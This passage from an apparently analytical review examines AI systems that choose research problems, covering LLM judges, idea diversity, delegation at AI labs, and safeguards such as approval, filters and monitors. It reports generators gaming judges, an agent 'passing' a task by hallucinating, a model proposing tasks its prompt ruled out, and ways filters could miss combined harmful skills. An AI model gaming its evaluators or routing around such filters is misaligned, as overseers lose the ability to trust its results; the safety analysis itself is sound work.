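Neither judge rated interestingness. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, came closer by having a judge rate the novelty and quality of claims that a program could check. Each claim is that some change to a neural network or its training helps more, or less, under a particular condition. They took the claims from two benchmarks, NAS-Bench-201 and HPOBench, which already contain the results for every combination, so the program only has to look up the results.

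Claude Opus then repeatedly rewrote the instructions and steps for generating claims, keeping changes that raised the judge's score. Yang and Shi compared the result with a plain request for ten hypotheses, over 24 new runs of each. The judge, also Claude Opus, scored each set of claims from 2 to 20:

| Benchmark and generator | True claims, plain request | True claims, optimised | Judge's score, plain request | Judge's score, optimised |
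|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 79% | 43% | – | – |
| NAS-Bench-201, Claude Opus 5.5 | 87% | 28% | 8.25 | 8.88 |
| NAS-Bench-201, GPT-6 Astra | 69% | 26% | 8.04 | 8.63 |
| HPOBench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 82% | 43% | 8.12 | 9.17 |
| HPOBench, Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 42% | 8.17 | 9.96 |
| HPOBench, GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 35% | 8.33 | 8.63 |

The new instructions banned two kinds of claim as obvious to experts. These were also the kinds most often true, which explains part of the drop. The ban doesn't explain all of it, at least on HPOBench, where 35 to 43 per cent of the optimised claims were true, compared with 80 to 96 per cent of claims of the same kind from the plain request.

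Less obvious claims might be expected to be wrong more often, which could excuse the optimised version's errors. Yang and Shi therefore also measured how far the number of true claims exceeded what a panel of other models expected. The optimised version did worse on this measure in four of the six comparisons. It did better in the other two, but at least half of that gain came from a smaller penalty for false claims, because the panel had doubted them too.

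This is the closest of these experiments to the OMNI prediction, but the direct evidence is limited. It concerns one set of instructions from one run of the optimiser, and a much narrower kind of claim than most research ideas. Tong and colleagues trained an idea generator against their citation judge, but only other language models rated it. They acknowledge that nobody tested its ideas by experiment, so the generator may have learned to propose better ideas or only ideas that language models like.

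The judges also have faults that a generator could exploit without any training. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) found that language-model judges rate research questions written by models as highly novel, and strongly prefer them to the questions researchers had asked in their papers. Experts preferred the researchers' questions, which they considered broader and less obvious. A system that combines such a judge with a model that writes questions would therefore give high novelty scores to narrow questions.

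### Thousands of ideas, few of them different

The second problem starts with a shortage of distinct ideas. Si and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 ideas on each topic, then compared their embeddings and counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier one was above 0.8. New ideas became rarer as the model wrote more, until the number of distinct ideas hardly grew. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct, so anyone ranking the full set was choosing among only that many different ideas.

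The figure of 200 may be too low, because an idea counted only if it differed from every earlier one. If two different ideas had a 1 per cent chance of scoring above 0.8, and the comparisons were independent, a new idea would have an 87 per cent chance of matching at least one of 200 others. Even so, most of the 4,000 ideas could be distinct only if the model's output were far more varied than it looks.

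Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, studied repetition on a larger scale. They combined five ways of generating ideas, including versions of The AI Scientist and Co-Scientist, with five language models, and produced 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas from medicine to sociology. They instructed the models to produce novel ideas. Each idea started from five related papers, and all but the simplest method could search for more.

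Breadth, measured as the average distance between the embeddings of two ideas in the same area, was 0.554 for the agents' ideas and 0.599 for human papers, a difference of 7.5 per cent. The agents' ideas also stayed closer to their five starting papers, at an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five. About 90 per cent of the agents' ideas included a method that was absent from the starting papers, but only 10.5 per cent included a new question, which suggests that the agents mostly looked for new ways to answer questions people had already chosen.

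The comparison of distances is somewhat unfair to the agents, because they had to begin from all five papers, whereas a human paper may cite just one of them in passing while working on something else. Tang and Yang's main text also gives no figure for how often human papers ask new questions, so 10.5 per cent is hard to judge. The difference in breadth is better evidence, though it is modest.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents worked on questions from unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote each paper noticed that the agents' hypotheses resembled their own first approaches. The agents also settled on unpromising approaches too quickly. First ideas are often sensible, but they are also the ones other people are most likely to have had.

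### Similar answers from different models

Using several models may not solve the problem. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models often have similar ideas. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two models from the same family wrote exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth.

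Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these numbers lack a proper comparison. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they look similar even when their ideas differ. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is real but smaller than the raw figures suggest. Neither group collected human answers to the same requests.

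They also re-examined the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Among 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent compared time to a river. Others compared it to a pickpocket, a glacier or a calligrapher. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. The models usually give the same metaphor for time, but they also produce alternatives that a system could look for.

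These were short pieces of writing, so Tang and Yang's data on research ideas are more relevant. Those data show only a small benefit from using different models. The average distance between ideas from two different models in the same area was 0.570, which closes about a third of the gap between the agents' ideas and the human papers.

### Why a shared judge narrows a field

Even with a varied supply of ideas, a shared judge can reduce the variety of what people pursue. Suppose ten laboratories each choose among the same ten directions, all equally promising. If each laboratory uses its own judge, and the judges' small errors are unrelated, the laboratories will pursue about 6.5 different directions on average:

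$$10 \times \left(1 - 0.9^{10}\right) \approx 6.5$$

Suppose ten laboratories are choosing among ten equally good research directions. If they all use the same judge and take its first choice, they all pursue the same direction. No laboratory has made a bad choice, since the directions are equally good, but the other nine directions go unexplored, and the tenth laboratory to test the chosen one learns much less from it than the first.

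A judge's errors do more damage when many laboratories share it. Suppose any one judge has an 80 per cent chance of dismissing an unusual idea that would work. Ten independent judges would all dismiss it only about 11 per cent of the time (0.8 to the tenth power), but a single judge shared by ten laboratories would dismiss it for all of them 80 per cent of the time. Improving the judge reduces this risk, but more laboratories will then want to use it.

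### Human science follows fashion too

One could reply that researchers also crowd into popular topics, copy each other's methods and write what journals want. Tang and Yang's results give this some support. They collected the most common tenth of keywords in each field's papers from the following year. Human papers that built on the starting literature covered 36.5 per cent of these keywords, and the agents' ideas covered 28.5 per cent. Tang and Yang count this against the agents because it suggests that the agents are worse at anticipating where research is going. But it could also mean that people follow fashion more closely, since the most common keywords also reflect what is fashionable that year.

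Human fashions in research still leave room for dissent. The safety researchers in the study by Baig and colleagues hardly agreed about which proposals were better, so they would probably have worked on different things if left alone. A field that takes its advice from one model loses some of that useful disagreement. Despite such fashions, human papers were more varied than the agents' ideas in 11 of the 12 fields that Tang and Yang studied, all except mathematics.

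### Remedies and how well they work

Archives and assigned topics have the clearest effect on variety. In the comparison by Zhong and colleagues, the two together raised one model's idea diversity from under 20 per cent to over 50, though the result can't show how much each contributed. Assigning topics also moves part of the problem selection to the person or program that chooses them.

Searching the literature seems to help agents move away from their starting papers. In Tang and Yang's study, the average distance was 0.265 for the method without a search tool and 0.313 to 0.382 for the four with one, though these methods also differed in other ways. In Agent Laboratory, the method with the greatest distance, agents were told to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Yet its ideas had the lowest breadth of the five, so the agents had apparently left the starting papers in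 similar directions.

Simpler changes to the prompt may also help. Jiang and colleagues found that most answers remained very similar even with a sampling method meant to vary them, and suggested that developers also need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues disagree that the evidence points to training and report that prompting alone reliably increased the measured variety.

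Mixed judges have a less consistent record, and they help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. When Yang and Shi had GPT-6 Astra score the claims optimised for Claude Opus, it also rated them about 1 point higher for novelty, but lower for quality by nearly as much. Its total score rose by at most 0.33 points, compared with 0.46 to 1.92 when Claude Opus scored them again, so a second judge would have removed most of the false improvement. But in Zhou's experiment, a strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers that the generator had learned to write.

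Averaging several judges' scores can cancel some errors and make it harder to find ways to trick the judges, but if every laboratory uses the average, they all still get the same ranking. To keep pursuing a variety of problems, laboratories would have to follow different judges or choose at random among the highest-ranked ideas.

Where a program can check some of the ideas, it makes sense to reward the ones that prove true. Yang and Shi also ran their optimiser with a score that counted only true claims that other models had doubted. One of two runs found a better procedure, which drafts 30 claims and then keeps 10 in a separate step. With Claude Sonnet on NAS-Bench-201, the share of true claims rose slightly, from 79 to 83 per cent, and more of the claims were true than the panel expected. The gain depends heavily on a few recurring claims, and this method can't be used for questions whose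 worth takes years to establish.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues proposed, but did not test, retraining the model of interestingness on fresh human feedback as often as necessary. This targets the right problem, because people would be rating the tasks that the generator had learned to exploit.

Work by Salimi and colleagues gives a rough idea of what such feedback could do. They collected 177 proposals from several training runs, had seven experts label each one, and used the labels to improve the judge. The first version was correct in 85 per cent of the cases where it rewarded a proposal. The final version, in which two models debate each proposal and a third decides, rewarded none wrongly. However, they had refined the judge on the same 177 cases. Even on new cases, a perfect record over 177 rewards would be compatible with a true error rate of almost 2 per cent, and a generator that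 writes many thousands of ideas needs only one way to fool the judge. The experts would have to keep labelling new proposals throughout training.

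## How much of the choice people still make, and why it matters for safety

One way to keep people involved is to have experts correct a judge throughout training. Before a system starts, people also shape what it works on by choosing its problem, its field or the robot it will train. Systems differ a good deal in how many of these decisions people leave to them.

### From a fixed problem to an open instruction

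People leave a system the least choice when they fix both the problem and the evaluator. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, people supply a starting program and code that scores every new version. Language models write changes, and the system builds on the versions that score well. In Autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better. Neither system can switch to a more worthwhile problem.

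Agents can still make many choices within such limits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project from April 2026 in which Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a gap that they closed:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The score measures how much of the gap is recovered between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If these were 60 and 80 per cent, a result of 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result also didn't transfer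 cleanly to full-scale models, so the nearly perfect score did not mean that the agents had solved the wider problem.

The table orders some of the systems by what people fix:

| System | What people fix | What the system decides | What checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, Autoresearch | The problem and the score | How to solve it | The score |
| Co-Scientist | The research goal | Which answers to propose, and their ranking | Scientists' choice of what to test, then laboratory work |
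| The AI Scientist | A template or topic | Which question to study and, in the later version, how to measure success | A literature search, experiments and reviews |
| OMNI-EPIC | A simulator, a robot, three starting tasks and a request for learnable, interesting tasks | Which task to add and what counts as success | A language model's screening, and code that a model wrote |

The checks become less independent of the system towards the bottom of the table. AlphaEvolve can't change how it is scored, whereas OMNI-EPIC writes the test that its agents have to pass. But the risk also depends on what the system can affect and who acts on its output. OMNI-EPIC's worst idea would only move a simulated robot, while a bad suggestion from Co-Scientist could lead to a real experiment with a toxic substance.

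### Who picked the mathematics problems

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with claimed solutions to open problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems during an evaluation, so the model did not find them itself. It isn't clear who compiled the list or by what criteria.

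According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI also chose which results were significant enough to publish. The model's role was to find the proofs, which puts this work near AlphaEvolve in the table.

It is harder to establish how much people guided the proofs. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI did not release the prompts, so readers cannot check whether they left the approach to the model or suggested a promising method. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating the single-prompt claim as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate the results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased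 Model* adds that a few results, including one on the Riemann zeta function, did not follow the standard procedure.

About 42 per cent of the main results have a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Checking a proof in Lean can catch such errors, but it doesn't show whether the problem was worth solving. Mathematicians had already made that judgement for long-standing open problems.

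### What the leading laboratories delegate

Company research is harder to assess because outsiders don't see most of the decisions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the use of agents inside four leading laboratories for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. According to Kanke, METR found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

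OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a similar account of the company's work in September. OpenAI claims to have built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its staff still set the research agenda, choose which ideas to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

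OpenAI supports this with a breakdown of the text its coding agents produce. The breakdown uses a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI that separates deciding what to work on from designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text. This is weak evidence, because an agent could have a large influence on priorities with very little text. A decision to drop one project for another may take a single sentence, while the code for the new project takes thousands of lines.

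Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents evidently needed steering even after someone had chosen the task for them.

Anthropic's best-known figure sounds as if it contradicts all this. In September 2026, the company announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains the Epoch AI scale behind the claim, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). The upper levels are:

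| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large portions of a task | Direct it closely |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt | Write the prompt and supervise |
| AL5 | Identifies the problem, works out what to do, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | Nothing |

A system can lead a task without having chosen it. A system fully chooses its own problems only at AL5, and Anthropic found no work at that level in any area it measured.

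Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The index also covers only work that leaves a record. If a researcher asks Claude over lunch which of three projects looks best and follows the answer, the project may look like a person chose it.

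### A test of research decisions

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude could make some of researchers' decisions. The company found 129 moments in real working sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. Several Claude models, given only the work up to that point, proposed a next step. Another Claude, which had access to the rest of the session, then judged whether the researcher's step or the model's was better. The judge preferred Opus 4.5's step in 51 per cent of comparisons and the newer Mythos Preview's in 64 per cent.

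The test favours the models, because every comparison is with a human choice that had gone badly. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. Suppose both rates apply to the same model, and let w be the share of a researcher's decisions that are detours. The model would win more than half of all comparisons only if

$$0.64w + 0.20(1 - w) > 0.5$$

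which requires w to be above about 0.68. A researcher would have to go wrong in more than two decisions out of three before it made sense to follow the model every time. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence that models are improving than that they already choose better than people. A person had also chosen the problem in every session.

### How far outsiders can check

METR later spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research and published its conclusions in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR found people remained in control and used AI mostly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but considered the true figure very uncertain, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times.

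Readers can't check much of this themselves. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to verify. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster and so increase the risks.

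That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had already observed that evidence about automated AI research depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. All the accounts agree that people still set the agenda, and all rest on information the companies chose to give.

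### Why people may hand over the choice

Even if people choose every research direction today, faster agents make it costly to keep doing so. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, shows why. If a share h of the work stays with people and everything else becomes a times faster, the whole process speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/a}$$

Anthropic describes setting direction as a single-digit percentage of its work. Take h to be 5 per cent:

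| Speed-up of everything else | Speed-up of the whole process | Share of time spent on the human part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 34% |
| 100 | 16.8 | 84% |

If people still do their 5 per cent of the work at the old speed, the process can become at most 20 times faster. To go further, a laboratory would have to hurry the decisions people make or delegate them. Anthropic already reports that its staff have far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue, and that human code review has become a bottleneck. The formula leaves out limits such as computing power, but laboratories still have an incentive to hurry or delegate these decisions.

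The choice of problems also affects safety directly, because it determines how much effort goes into safety research. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that safety work received about 6 per cent of the company's computing power for AI research in a sample week in July 2026. Anthropic calls this figure conservative, because work that helped safety and capability equally was counted as capability. People who make this allocation have biases, but their successors don't learn their values from the experiments they fund. If a model made the allocation, a small bias in its judgement could influence how the next model was trained, and that model might then make later allocations.

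### Control and creativity

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman described a more general difficulty in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020). People want an open-ended system because it can produce things they wouldn't have thought of, but this also means they can't list in advance everything it might produce and rule out the harmful parts. Tighter control makes the system more predictable but may prevent the discoveries it was built to make.

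Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make part of this tension precise. They consider an observer who watches a system produce a series of things, such as aircraft designs, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is *novel* if, whatever the observer has seen so far, there is always a later item that is harder to predict:

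$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)]$$

It is *learnable* if seeing more of the history always makes a given item easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t < t' < T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t', T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)]$$

A system is open-ended for an observer if its outputs always get more surprising and the observer always learns from them. Suppose an engineering student who has seen 10 designs predicts the 20th with an error of 5 and the 30th with an error of 8. The designs are getting more surprising. If the error for the 20th falls to 3 once the student has seen 15 designs, the student is also learning from them.

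The definition makes open-endedness depend on the observer. A mouse would find the aircraft novel but learn nothing from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of flight might find nothing new. Interestingness is part of the error measure, because the observer decides which features are worth predicting.

A machine with a better memory than ours could go on learning from its own discoveries even when people can no longer follow them. It would still be making progress by its own standard, but nobody could tell a valuable discovery from a dangerous one. Hughes and colleagues therefore give human observers priority where safety is concerned, and want such systems guided towards knowledge that people can understand and benefit from, not just towards what is interesting to machines.

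They are more hopeful than this warning suggests, and argue that people will need open-ended discovery to manage the risks of superhuman AI, much as societies have developed new norms and institutions to govern more capable people. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on the dangers, arguing that a system whose outputs feed its own later development is harder to keep aligned, predictable and under control. OMNI-EPIC has a harmless version of this problem, because its faulty success checks can distort its choice of later tasks.

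The two positions are compatible. Open-ended systems could both help find safety measures and create new risks, and which effect is larger may depend on who controls the range of problems. Neither paper settles this by experiment.

### Is it still a narrow tool?

People often think narrow AI is easier to control than a general system. A system that chooses its own problems doesn't seem narrow, though each problem may still have a fixed and limited test.

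AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which improved by playing against itself, is the best argument for calling such a system narrow. Hughes and colleagues consider it open-ended because during training it kept producing strategies that surprised expert players and that they could learn from. They also consider it narrow. The rules of Go determine which moves are legal and how a game is won, and more play will not lead the program to problems outside Go. *Absolute Zero* is similar in some ways, since its model writes its own problems, but only three kinds of Python task, and each answer is checked by running a program.

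The opposing argument is that a test limits which answers count but doesn't limit what the system can ask. A program that proves theorems, optimises chips and designs proteins might have a reliable test for each job, and few people would call it narrow. A test also doesn't control how the system reaches its answer. For example, the NetHack agents trained with Motif passed the test for finding the Oracle by hallucinating one.

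Skills can also spread beyond the tasks a system practises. Training the *Absolute Zero* model on Python problems it wrote itself raised its average score on standard tests that included mathematics. That model had also been trained on a wide range of text before it wrote its first problem, whereas AlphaGo was trained only on Go.

The disagreement is partly about whether "narrow" describes each task or the whole system, and the whole system matters more for safety. AlphaGo is narrow because it deals only with a Go board, and its fixed test for success is only part of that restriction. An agent built on a general language model, with internet access and permission to choose its own projects, would not be narrow even if each project ended with an automatic test.

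### Approving problems, restricting domains and filtering tasks

The simplest safeguard is to have a person approve each problem before the system starts on it. This is practical when there are few problems, as when people picked three of The AI Scientist's roughly 40 ideas, but large deployments leave little time for it. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked each action before the agent carried it out. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people received only about 50 of them.

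Approving problems should take less time than approving actions, because one problem can lead to thousands of actions. It can also stop a dangerous project before it produces anything. But the reviewer has to foresee where the work will lead. The safety researchers in the *TASTE* study hardly agreed on which proposals were worthwhile. They might agree more readily on which ones were dangerous, but the study didn't test that.

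Restricting the domain works best when the restriction is part of the environment. OMNI-EPIC's robot can't leave its simulator, whatever task the model invents. Written restrictions are weaker, since OMNI-EPIC's prompt ruled out tasks that required lifting or carrying, but the model still proposed some during a long run without training.

Restrictions also limit what a system can discover. Hughes and colleagues cite AdA, an agent trained in a world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month, partly because the world wasn't rich enough. This is some of the clearest evidence for the tension between control and creativity, though the size of the agent's network also limited its progress.

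When a company restricts work on its riskiest AI model, it can move the computing power to others. In August 2026, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments because of evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, the number of processors allocated to reinforcement learning for models of that class fell by a further 59 per cent. Most of that computing power went into training and experiments on other models, whose allocation rose by 17 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall. Whether this made the research safer depends on what the other models were used for.

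A harm filter rejects dangerous tasks automatically. *Absolute Zero* uses one that rejects programs containing certain Python packages. It is fast and predictable, but it can't detect a harmful purpose in a program that uses only permitted packages. A language model could assess the purpose, but it might be too lenient. In *SoundnessBench*, models with an ordinary prompt approved 74 per cent of unsound research plans. Danger may be easier to detect than bad experimental design, so this result is a reason to test such filters but doesn't prove that they fail.

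A count of rejections isn't an adequate test. Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion agent decisions the company analysed in August, or roughly 21,000. That shows how often the monitor intervened, but not how many harmful actions it missed or harmless ones it stopped. Measuring the misses would require planting harmful actions and counting how many got through.

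Filters and human approval can work together. Suppose a system proposes 10,000 tasks, of which 10 are harmful, and a filter flags 9 of those along with 1 per cent of the harmless ones. People then review roughly 109 tasks instead of 10,000, but one harmful task still gets through. If the system also trains its task generator to get past the filter, the generator may learn to write more harmful tasks that the filter misses.

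A filter that examines one task at a time can also miss harm that comes from a combination of tasks. An agent might learn to find weaknesses in a program, to write code that copies itself and to hide network traffic. Each could pass as a reasonable exercise in computer security, but an agent that had mastered all three could use them together to cause harm. To catch this, the filter would need to compare each proposed task with the skills already in the archive, as OMNI-EPIC does when it screens for novelty.
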